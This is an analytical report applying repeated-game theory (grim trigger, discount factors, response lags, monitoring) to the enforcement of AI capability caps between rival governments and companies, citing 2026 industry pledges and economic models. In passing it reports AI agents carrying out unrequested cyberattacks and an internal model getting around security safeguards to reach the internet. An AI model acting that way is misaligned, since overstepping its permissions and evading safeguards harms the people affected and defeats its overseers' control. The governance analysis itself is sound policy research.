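# Time horizons and discounting in keeping AI restraint agreements

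## What a self-enforcing AI cap is and why patience matters

An AI restraint agreement is a promise between rival governments or companies to hold back the development of artificial intelligence. Its central term is a capability cap, an agreed limit on how capable AI systems may become or how fast they may advance. For years, most calls for such limits came from campaigners and academics. During 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies joined them, at least in public.

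Suppose two rivals sign a cap on AI development. Either could later breach it, secretly or openly, and nobody could force them to stop. No court or police force has authority over both the United States and China, and companies in different countries answer to different laws. What would make the two sides keep the agreement?

The standard explanation for why rivals would keep an AI cap comes from the theory of repeated games, a branch of economics. A cap can be self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it because it expects to do better that way than by breaching, since a side that breaches today loses the other's restraint from tomorrow on. That loss deters only a side that cares enough about the future. A leader who expects to lose office next year may breach a cap that a more secure predecessor kept, even if the terms and the rival are the same.

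### What a cap can limit

An ability ceiling restricts what AI systems can do, usually by comparison with people. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argued for one in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people, and they want those limits to evolve over time. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, takes this to mean that there are no limits. He has a point, at least about enforcement, because a rival can hardly punish a breach if the two sides disagree about where the ceiling currently is.

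A compute limit restricts the computing power used to train a model. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, sets thresholds on the number of operations in a training run.

A speed limit restricts the rate of improvement without capping how capable AI can eventually become. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has adopted a small one as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better models. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human guidance.

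These limits differ in how easily a rival could spot a breach. Large training runs need chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders can count. A model's ability shows up only in tests, and a developer can keep its best model from the testers. A waiting period is probably the hardest to check from outside, because employees would breach it by using a model inside their own company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to have had this problem in mind in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He put outside evaluators with employee-like access first in his plan and called them the key to verifying any commitment to slow down.

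### Why breach wins if the game is played once

In the simplest case, each side decides once whether to keep the cap or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows one side's payoff for each combination of choices, measured as its gain in a year on a scale where the worst result is 0. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Rival keeps the cap | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This side keeps the cap** | C = 6 (mutual restraint) | S = 0 (restraint while the rival races) |
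| **This side races** | T = 10 (breach, unanswered) | R = 5 (mutual racing) |

Racing brings a side 10 rather than 6 if the rival keeps the cap, and 5 rather than 0 if the rival races. A side that looks only at this round should therefore breach, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up with 5 when they could have had 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and any payoffs in the order T > C > R > S produce it.

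For AI, the low value of S is the easiest part of that order to defend, since the fear of restraining alone recurs throughout the 2026 debate. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei's warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. Beyond that point, Amodei argued, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

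Whether C exceeds R is more debatable. The people who drafted the 2025 treaty admit that their cap would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaking sensitive information through inspections and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They favour it anyway because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous. A government that expects to do better in a race than under a cap has no reason to sign. More patience wouldn't change that, because patience only adds weight to future gains the government already expects.

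### Repetition, discounting and grim trigger

AI rivals train one model after another and watch each other, so a choice one side makes this year can affect how the other behaves next year. In this simplified example, each round of decisions lasts one year, which is also how long a rival needs to detect a breach and respond.

The weight a side gives to later rounds is its discount factor, written δ (delta). It is the value today of a payoff one period from now, as a fraction of the same payoff received now. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today, and the same payoff the year after is worth 8.1. A side can have a low δ because it is impatient or because it judges that it may not be around to collect.

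Each side needs a rule for responding to the other. The simplest is grim trigger, under which a side keeps the cap until either side breaches it, then races permanently. Against a rival that follows this rule, a side that keeps the cap gets 6 every year. A side that breaches gets 10 in the first year and 5 in every later year. Compared with keeping the cap, breaching therefore yields 4 more in the first year and 1 less in each year after that.

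The side's decision then depends on how much weight it gives those later losses. At δ = 0.9, the losses continue forever as 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … and total 9 in today's terms. That is well above 4, so the side keeps the cap. At δ = 0.5, the same losses total only 1, so the side breaches. The break-even value of δ lies between the two and depends only on T, C and R.

The threat behind grim trigger is believable because once one side is racing, the other side's best reply is to race too. Still, few governments would want to run an actual treaty this way. A single false alarm would lead both sides to race forever, and after a breach both would be tempted to forgive and start again. The rule is useful as a benchmark because permanent racing is the harshest punishment available in this game. If it cannot keep a side to the cap at a given δ, no milder response will.

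### What the folk theorem establishes

This example is an instance of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. According to the theorem, sufficiently patient players of a repeated game can sustain cooperation as an equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971), James Friedman proved the version that fits a cap most directly. It covers any outcome that gives every player more than they would get in some equilibrium of the one-round game. If δ is close enough to 1, the players can sustain that outcome by threatening to fall back on that equilibrium, and the threat stays credible throughout the game. Mutual restraint qualifies because it gives each side 6, while mutual racing gives each side 5.

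Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a more general result in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986). They showed that patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on them. This adds nothing in the two-sided cap game, because a side facing a racer can always race too, so the worst a rival can force on it is R. The theorem becomes useful when rivals have harsher punishments available, such as a trade embargo that also hurts the country imposing it. Someone must then be willing to punish despite the harm to themselves. With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin's solution is to reward those who punish, which requires that the players' interests differ enough for the group to reward a punisher without also rewarding the offender.

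These theorems show that cooperation is possible, not that it is likely. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium of the repeated game however patient the two sides are, because a side that expects its rival to race forever can do no better than race itself. There are also many equilibria between permanent restraint and permanent racing, including looser caps and caps that the two sides keep only some of the time. The economist Franklin Fisher made a similar complaint about using such theorems to study industries with a few large firms, since they don't predict what the firms will actually do. The test of patience is therefore better for rejecting a proposed cap than for approving one. With racing as the only penalty, full restraint cannot last if either side is too impatient, but it might or might not last if both are patient enough.

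Which equilibrium the players reach depends largely on what each expects the other to do, so even non-binding public declarations have some value.

The argument also works only if the game has no known last round. If both sides know which year is the last, neither has anything to lose by racing in that year. Neither then has a reason to hold back the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An uncertain end undermines restraint much less, because it works like a lower δ.

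### What rivals have proposed and done in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and by mid-September the list had grown to 1,386 names. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not propose a cap. They also observed that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, so in the terms of the game he was trying to shift expectations.

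Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training. He considered this urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. His plan starts with the embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to on its own. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent this, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

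Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, had endorsed the essay's direction, and Altman had also put off OpenAI's share listing. Berkowitz pointed out that it was not yet clear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in a signed pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he described as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a deliberately light one-page document built around "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Such audits could help expose a breach of a cap, but the pact contains no cap and amounts to self-policing. There is less in place between Washington and Beijing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the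 Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

The slowing so far has been unilateral. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic has put off the initial training of its next model until at least January, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls a delay of six weeks or more. Parekh also relays an awkward contrast between Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer almost absurdly small. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the danger point, in which case the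 waits would add 84 days in total.

The one-round game would lead us to expect small steps, because a company that slows down alone moves towards the payoff S and will not want to move far. A pledge like Anthropic's also contains no trigger, since its rivals have promised nothing in return. As of early December 2026, no two rivals had agreed on a capability cap.

The fullest description of what a self-enforcing AI cap might look like is Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal under which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI so that neither has to fear the other racing ahead. In the scenario, they reach agreement in 2029, hold AI to the level of top human experts, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Without the deal,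 superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, but calls it "plausible enough to aim for".

Plan A's calendar makes it harder for repetition to sustain cooperation. If either government came to expect a free-for-all from 2040, that year would become a known last round, and cooperation would unravel in the years before it. To prevent this, both governments would have to expect joint regulation to continue after the restart. The restart also comes eleven years after the signing. On the day it signed, a government with a yearly δ of 0.9 would value a benefit due in 2040 at about 31% of its full worth, and one with a δ of 0.8 would value it at about 9%.

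## How much patience a cap requires

In the yearly example, the break-even δ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. A few lines of algebra give the exact value, and a few more cover the realistic case in which a rival needs months to notice a breach and respond.

### The grim-trigger condition

Take a side whose rival follows grim trigger. If it keeps the cap, it receives C every year, which is worth this much today:

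C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ)

The sum has this short form because everything after the first term is the whole sum again, multiplied by δ.

If the side breaches, it receives T this year. From next year both sides race, and it receives R in every later year:

T + δR + δ²R + … = T + δR/(1 − δ)

Keeping the cap is at least as good as breaching it when

C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ)

Multiply both sides by 1 − δ:

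C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR

Collect the terms in δ on the left:

δ(T − R) ≥ T − C

Divide by T − R, which is positive:

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

The fraction on the right is the temptation ratio, θ (theta). Its numerator is the yearly gain from a breach before the rival responds, and its denominator is how far the breacher's payoff drops once the rival does. The example's payoffs of 10, 6 and 5 give θ = 4/5, so the break-even δ is 0.8. The same break-even δ applies to breaches planned for later years, because each side faces the same choice every year while the cap is intact.

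Political scientists and economists use the same condition for other agreements. Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides, *Repeated Games*, apply it to a trade pact that pays each side 10 a year, against 12 for a side that protects its market while the other does not, and 4 for each in a trade war. The threshold is only 0.25, because a side loses much more in a trade war than it gains by cheating. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI, has a threshold of 0.35. It uses the field's usual notation, with R for the "reward" of mutual cooperation and P for the "punishment" of mutual defection, so anyone who copies payoffs from such work should check the letters first.

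The condition leaves out S, the payoff from restraining alone, because S does not affect whether a side is tempted to breach against a rival that complies. S matters earlier, when a government decides whether it trusts the rival enough to sign. Patience can also make a deal harder to reach at that stage. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models the negotiation and enforcement of a treaty as two linked phases, and finds that a deal is easier to enforce when states care more about the future, but that these states also have more reason to hold out for better terms.

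The wording of grim trigger also matters. It starts the race after a breach by either side, including one's own. Magazinnik also considers a version that responds only to the other side's breach, and finds that the threat is then credible at just one exact value of δ. Under that version the breacher goes back to the cap the following year, so a patient victim would rather overlook the breach than end the agreement. Under the original rule the breacher keeps racing whatever the victim does, so the victim gains nothing by overlooking the breach.

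### When the response takes time

Yearly rounds imply a one-year response lag. If the rival instead needs n rounds to detect a breach and respond, the breacher collects T for n rounds before falling to R, and the same steps give δⁿ ≥ θ. With θ = 0.8, a side needs a δ of at least 0.8 if the response takes one year and about 0.89 if it takes two.

A real lag need not be a whole number of years, so it is easier to treat payoffs as a continuous flow. Let a payoff t years away carry the weight e^(−ρt), where ρ (rho) is the effective discount rate, the yearly rate at which a decision-maker's concern for the future shrinks from all causes together. Let L be the response lag in years. Keeping the cap forever is worth C/ρ. Breaching it is worth

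T(1 − e^(−ρL))/ρ + R·e^(−ρL)/ρ

where the first term covers the time before the rival responds and the second covers everything after. Multiply by ρ and compare with C:

C ≥ (1 − e^(−ρL))T + e^(−ρL)R

This has the same form as before, with e^(−ρL) in the place of δ. The condition is therefore e^(−ρL) ≥ θ, and taking logarithms gives the highest discount rate at which a side still keeps the cap:

ρ ≤ ln(1/θ)/L

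The discount rate and the lag appear only as a product, ρL, so the patience a cap requires depends on how long a breach goes unanswered. Halving the lag helps exactly as much as halving the discount rate. Treaty drafters can do something about the lag but very little about how much a president or chief executive cares about the next decade.

The lag lasts until the breacher feels the response, so detection is only part of it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models a verified pause between two AI powers, cites a 1989 US assessment of verification under START, the US–Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear arms. The assessment listed three separate tasks: collecting information, judging whether the cheating was significant, and having countermeasures ready in time. If inspectors take a month to detect a forbidden training run, the government then argues for four months, and restarting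 its own programme takes two more, the lag is seven months.

When the lag is uncertain, it is safest to use the longest plausible value. *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015) describes how theorists adapt strategies designed for instant monitoring. Each player waits out the longest possible delay before reacting, so that everyone has received the information. The drawback of waiting this long is a larger L.

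### A small temptation and a large one

Two illustrative cases show how much depends on θ.

In the small-temptation case, T = 3.2, C = 2.5 and R = 1.0, so θ = 0.7/2.2 = 0.318. Gan derives these payoffs from assumptions about what each country has at stake. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth 4, which rivals split evenly if both advance or both pause. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint, for example, is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

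In Gan's model, these numbers are the outcomes of a single game that ends in a final result. This report treats them as yearly flows that continue indefinitely so that they fit the repeated game. Gan does not endorse this treatment in the paper.

The large-temptation case represents a breach that might win a commanding position while it lasts, worth eight times as much per year as the cap. C and R stay the same but T rises to 20, which gives θ = 17.5/19 = 0.921.

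The table shows the highest discount rate that each case allows, along with the shortest time horizon, 1/ρ, that goes with it.

| Response lag | Small temptation: highest ρ per year | Small temptation: shortest horizon | Large temptation: highest ρ per year | Large temptation: shortest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6.87 | 1.7 months | 0.49 | 2.0 years |
| 6 months | 2.29 | 5.2 months | 0.16 | 6.1 years |
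| 12 months | 1.15 | 10.5 months | 0.082 | 12.2 years |
| 24 months | 0.57 | 21 months | 0.041 | 24.3 years |

With a one-year lag, a leader with a ρ of 1.15 would still keep the cap when the temptation is small, even though someone who cares so little about the future halves the weight of a payoff about every seven months. When the temptation is large, a leader would keep the cap only with a ρ no higher than 0.082, at which a payoff takes more than eight years to lose half its weight. This requires a horizon of about twelve years.

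When the temptation to break the cap is large, a faster response means that much less patience is required. With a lag of two months, a two-year horizon is enough. A two-month lag is still hard to achieve, because it has to cover detection, argument and action.

When the temptation is large, ρL can be at most about (C − R)/(T − R). This gives 1.5/19, or 0.079, in the large case, close to the exact 0.082. Doubling a large T therefore roughly halves the highest discount rate at which a cap can hold, and doubling the advantage of restraint over racing roughly doubles it. So a cap that brings its members more each year can hold with less patience, even if the payoff from cheating stays the same.

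### The price of a milder punishment

To limit the damage from a false alarm, the two sides could agree that a breach leads to one round of racing, after which both return to the cap. The breacher still gains T − C in the first round, but now loses C − R only once, in the second. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (T − C)/(C − R)

In the small-temptation case with yearly rounds, this is 0.7/1.5, so the side needs δ ≥ 0.467, compared with 0.318 under permanent racing. The highest tolerable ρ falls from 1.15 to 0.76. Two rounds of racing lower the threshold to 0.347, and three rounds lower it to 0.326. The first three years therefore provide nearly all the deterrent value of permanent racing, because a side near the threshold gives later years almost no weight.

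The large-temptation case requires much more patience. For a single round of racing to deter a breach, δ would have to be at least 17.5/1.5, or about 11.7, but δ cannot exceed 1. The breacher loses at most 1.5 in each year of racing, so even a side that valued the future as much as the present would have to expect twelve years of racing before its losses outweighed the gain of 17.5. Twenty years of racing deters only a side with a δ of at least 0.945, compared with 0.921 if the racing never ends.

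Magazinnik derives the general condition for a punishment of any length and notes that a finite punishment always requires more patience than grim trigger, though players who make mistakes may still prefer it. For an AI cap, a finite punishment seems well worth using when the temptation to cheat is small. When the temptation is large, there is little patience to spare, so negotiators who soften the penalty would need to shorten the lag or find a sanction that hurts more than racing does.

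### How people misuse the test

An analyst who wants a particular answer can get it most easily by choosing the payoffs. Nobody has measured T, C or R for advanced AI, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Raising T from 3.2 to 20 cuts the tolerable discount rate by a factor of fourteen, and a respectable paper could use either value.

Published models of AI races differ even more than that. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the payoff in each round is 2.4 for a player who is unsafe alone, 2 each if both are unsafe and 1 each if both are safe. Using these values as T, R and C gives a θ of 3.5. No δ can be that high, so the round payoffs alone cannot sustain restraint. The experiment becomes a dilemma only because unsafe players also run a growing risk of losing everything, and safe play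 is jointly better once that risk passes about 13%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes different assumptions, under which the leading country prefers to honour a pause that its rival is keeping, provided it considers a disaster bad enough. T is then below C, so even a government with no interest in later rounds would comply.

Gan's results shift in the same way. With the baseline payoffs, the two countries can sustain a pause until month 18.9. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with simulated ones from a scenario in which full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1 at the same monitoring cost.

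A more honest use of the test is to leave T open and work out how large it would have to be to break the cap. Rearranging the condition gives a break-even value of

T = (C − R·e^(−ρL))/(1 − e^(−ρL))

If C = 2.5 and R = 1.0, as before, and the lag is one year, a side with ρ = 0.2 keeps the cap as long as an unanswered breach is worth less than about 9.3 a year. With a two-month lag, the threshold rises to about 47. People who disagree about the value of a breach can at least argue about whether it is above or below these thresholds.

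Another common shortcut is to treat detection as instant. As L shrinks towards zero, the highest tolerable ρ grows without limit and almost any cap looks safe. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh suggest how misleading that can be. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms learn with a delay that a rival has stopped developing. If the delay is too long, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium even though instant news would have ruled it out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and finds that at intermediate levels of risk the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is below a definite limit.

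In the second model, a breacher keeps the lead it built up during the lag. The simple formula misses this because it assumes that the breacher drops all the way to R once its rival responds. If a lasting lead left the breacher with 1.5 a year instead of 1.0 in the small-temptation case, θ would rise to 0.412 and the highest ρ would fall from 1.15 to 0.89. If it left the breacher with 2.5 or more, no amount of patience would save the cap. According to Gan, one year into a pause a secret programme in the trailing country would catch up with the frozen frontier in 8.6 months, so a discovery after ten months would come too late to preserve the other side's lead.

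Detection may also fail altogether. If a breach has only a probability p of ever drawing a response, the condition for a side that weighs outcomes by their probability becomes p·e^(−ρL) ≥ θ. However patient the side is, p must then be at least θ. In the small-temptation case that is 32%, exactly the chance of detection that Gan calculates is enough to deter a breach in a model without discounting. (Gan also points out that a breach would still succeed 68% of the time at that level of monitoring, so a government that wants assurance as well as deterrence needs more monitoring.) In the large-temptation case p must be at least 92%. Even a 95% chance of a response after one year lowers the highest tolerable ρ from 0.082 to 0.031, a horizon of about 32 years.

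The quality of the evidence matters as well as its speed. *Topics in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024), an MIT lecture, summarises work showing that cooperation depends on how precise the monitoring is relative to how impatient the players are. Even very patient players may fail to cooperate if the signals are poor enough. The lecture's two-period example should worry governments that rely on their own secret intelligence. Each player sees a private signal of what the other did, and the errors in the two signals are unrelated. A player who is confident that the other will cooperate then dismisses any bad signal as an error, which leaves the other free to cheat. The example excludes mixed strategies, and theorists have found ways around the problem, which also largely disappears when both players see nearly the same evidence. That is an argument for joint inspectors whose findings go to both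 capitals.

Finally, both sides have to satisfy the condition, each with its own θ and ρ, so it isn't enough to test only the party that seems more likely to pass. The lag in a side's test is the time its rival needs to respond, so a country with excellent intelligence reduces its rival's temptation to cheat but not its own.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, consider two firms that keep prices high without an enforceable contract. A firm with a share s of the market needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s, because a smaller firm has more customers to win by cheating and less to lose afterwards. If the shares are 70% and 30%, the larger firm needs only 0.3 and the smaller one 0.7. Gan finds a similar pattern between countries. If the leading country expects 55% of the control in an open race instead of half,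 the trailing country gains less from the pause and is more tempted to break it. The last date at which the two can support the agreement then moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

Averaging the two governments' values of ρ is no better. Suppose one government has ρ = 0.05, the other has ρ = 0.20, and both face the large temptation with a six-month lag, where the limit is 0.16. Their average of 0.125 is below the limit, but the second government would still breach.

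The same caution applies to a single party whose patience changes over time. Dal Bó (2007), in *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*, found that when firms' discount factor varies, the prices and profits they can sustain rise with its average level but fall with its volatility. A government whose ρ is usually 0.10 would pass the six-month test in most years but could break the cap in a year when its ρ jumped to 0.30.

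## How the test changes when racing endangers both sides

The simple patience test treats mutual racing as a lower income that continues forever. Many people who want a cap fear a disaster that would leave neither side with any income. That possibility changes the test, because a side that breaches risks its own future as well as its rival's.

In the first illustrative example, the yearly payoffs are T = 10, C = 6 and R = 5, and the response lag is one year. If every year in which anyone races ends with a 10% chance of a disaster that wipes out all later payoffs, the break-even discount factor falls from 0.80 to about 0.65, so a less patient side can now keep the cap. However, even if disaster were certain after one year of racing, a side with a discount factor below 0.4 would still breach, because it prefers 10 now and nothing afterwards to 6 every year.

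### Racing and pacing around a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh build this danger into the game. Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits permanently. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster arrives, depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. If that firm is already above it, a pause therefore doesn't remove the risk until the threshold catches up.

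A firm's profits rise with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's at rate β, where α is larger than β. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed g.

Suppose first that the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster than if both pace, by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that races while its rival keeps pacing gains more, (1 − g)α, because it also pulls ahead. Whether racing is worth the danger depends on how the hazard compares with these two rates.

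| Hazard | Which pattern is an equilibrium | Range if α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1.0 |

In the first region, even two firms that trusted each other completely would rather race, so they would gain nothing from a cap. The middle region resembles the prisoner's dilemma, and neither firm can end a race there by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit if it slows until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it races immediately. Racing earns only 1.5% more, but that is enough to keep the race going.

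Above the upper cutoff, a leading firm would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, because a period without risk is worth more to the firm than the lead it gives up.

These results assume that the firms respond only to their current positions and ignore who broke a promise. Fudenberg and Koh also consider pacing enforced by grim trigger. As long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent pacing is possible exactly when each firm values it at least as highly as mutual racing. With the profits described here, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as before.

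### When patience matters

With a constant hazard, neither cutoff depends on the discount rate. The firms in this version see each other's moves instantly, so a firm that breaks the agreement has no time to gain before a response. This fits the simple formula, in which any amount of patience is enough when the response lag is zero.

Patience matters again if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold. A race then starts out fairly safe and becomes more dangerous, and an impatient firm gives most weight to the early, safer part. Fudenberg and Koh define an "effective hazard" as the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the growing hazard does. They prove that it falls or stays the same as the discount rate r rises.

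The effect can be large. In one example they keep α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 and let the hazard rise by about 6.41 for each unit of distance, which gives an effective hazard of 0.9 at r = 3. Applying their formula to the same technology at other discount rates gives these values:

| Discount rate r | Effective hazard | Equilibrium patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 | Pacing only |
| 3 | 0.90 | Both |
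| 4 | 0.74 | Both |
| 7 | 0.47 | Racing only |

The changes come at discount rates of about 2.5 and 6.5. So two analysts could agree on every technical fact about the danger and still disagree about whether a cap could hold, because they disagree about how much the firms care about the future.

Patient rivals, however, might agree on something more dangerous than a cap. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs and r plus the hazard is below α, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both do better than under permanent pacing. Each firm must be patient enough to wait for its turn. With α = 2 and a hazard of 0.6, r must be below 1.4.

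### How long a breach can stay hidden

AI companies usually have more capable models internally than the ones they sell. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm deploys new capability after a fixed lag L, and that the capability becomes visible, earns profits and creates risk only from then on. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds up a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps after its rival starts racing too.

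Their formula for the value of such a breach takes a familiar form when the hazard is a constant λ. Let T, C and R now stand for total values instead of yearly payoffs:

T = 1/(r + λ − α + βg), for racing against a rival that never responds

C = 1/(r − g(α − β)), for pacing together

R = 1/(r + λ − α + β), for racing together

Pacing survives if e^(−uL) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R), where u = r + λ − α + βg. This is the simple test with u in place of the effective discount rate. The hazard raises u because a breacher may not survive to collect later profits, while growth in the breacher's own profits lowers u.

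With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the three values at r = 3 are 0.417, 0.400 and 0.345. The temptation ratio is 0.232 and u is 2.4, so pacing can be sustained with lags of up to about 0.61 time units. At r = 4, the ratio barely changes, to 0.223, but u rises to 3.4 and the longest sustainable lag falls to 0.44. These lags and the others in the next table are calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formula.

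| Constant hazard | Longest lag at r = 2 | Longest lag at r = 3 | Longest lag at r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | None | None |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 or more | Any | Any | Any |

In this example, the tolerable lag depends more on the danger than on patience. Raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the lag about seven times as long, while halving the discount rate from 4 to 2 only slightly more than doubles it. At a hazard of 1.0 or more, a side that breaches ends up worse off even if the rival never responds, so the lag no longer matters. Racing is still an equilibrium at every lag, as in the simpler game.

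The model's time unit has no fixed length, so the tolerable lag of 0.61 units depends on the unit chosen. If the unit is one year, the lag is about seven months, a hazard of 0.9 means a 59% chance of disaster within a year of crossing the threshold, and a discount rate of r = 3 means that a payoff a year away counts for only 5% of its value. If the unit is ten years, the lag is about six years, the hazard is 0.09 a year and the discount rate is 0.3 a year. The second reading seems closer to what most people have in mind, but the model gives no basis for choosing between them.

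The model supports opening companies' internal work to outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh, like Amodei, suggest embedded evaluators, such as staff from the evaluation group METR, who would shorten the lag by seeing an AI system before its release.

### Persuading a racing rival to stop

A firm that keeps a cap needs to know that its rival hasn't started racing, but once both firms are racing, each needs to know that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh study the second case in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, stopping is permanent and only further development creates risk, so the danger disappears once both firms stop.

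If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race goes no further than the point where the extra profit from more capability no longer justifies the hazard, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops at this point knows its rival will notice and stop too. The discount rate does not affect this limit.

It does once news travels slowly. Suppose a firm learns that its rival has stopped after a random delay, and that ω (omega) is the rate at which the news arrives, so that the average delay is 1/ω. In an example with a constant hazard λ, racing forever is an equilibrium if ω is below

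rα/(λ − α + β)

With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the threshold is 1/15, so the average delay can be up to 15 time units before this happens. Doubling r to 0.2 halves the limit to 7.5. As in the simple test, the discount rate and the delay matter only through their product.

Even above this threshold, each firm would like the other to stop first, because the firm that stops second gains a little extra capability while it waits to learn that the other has stopped. This advantage shrinks as monitoring gets faster. When monitoring is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the limit falls roughly in line with the average delay. Faster monitoring therefore makes firms stop earlier as well as more reliably.

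That conclusion assumes that both firms are rational and know it. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With medium trust, rational firms might all stop together or all race. With high trust, a firm is willing to stop first, although two rational firms might still race.

Faster monitoring can make it harder for both firms to stop together. In the paper's example, each firm believes there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Both can agree to stop at the same moment if news of whether the other has stopped takes more than about 2.3 time units to arrive on average. If news arrives faster, each firm prefers to keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped, so a simultaneous stop fails. Cooperation becomes possible again only when the average delay falls below about 0.56,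 because a firm can then risk stopping first. A modest improvement in inspections could therefore undermine a simultaneous halt unless negotiators also arrange for one side to stop first.

Less patient firms also need more trust before they will go first. In the example, with a delay of 0.56, raising the discount rate from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the required probability that the rival is rational from about 8% to 15%, as calculated from the same formulas.

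### Paying for enough monitoring

Neither of these models includes the cost of monitoring. Gan includes it in a game between two governments that covers one "review block", the set of decisions at a single public review date. The leading country proposes a level of monitoring, measured as the expected number of findings per month if a country is cheating. If the other country accepts, each pays its share of the cost and then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. If an inspection exposes a lone cheater in time, the country that kept the pause decides whether to restart its own programme or keep waiting. The block then runs to a final outcome.

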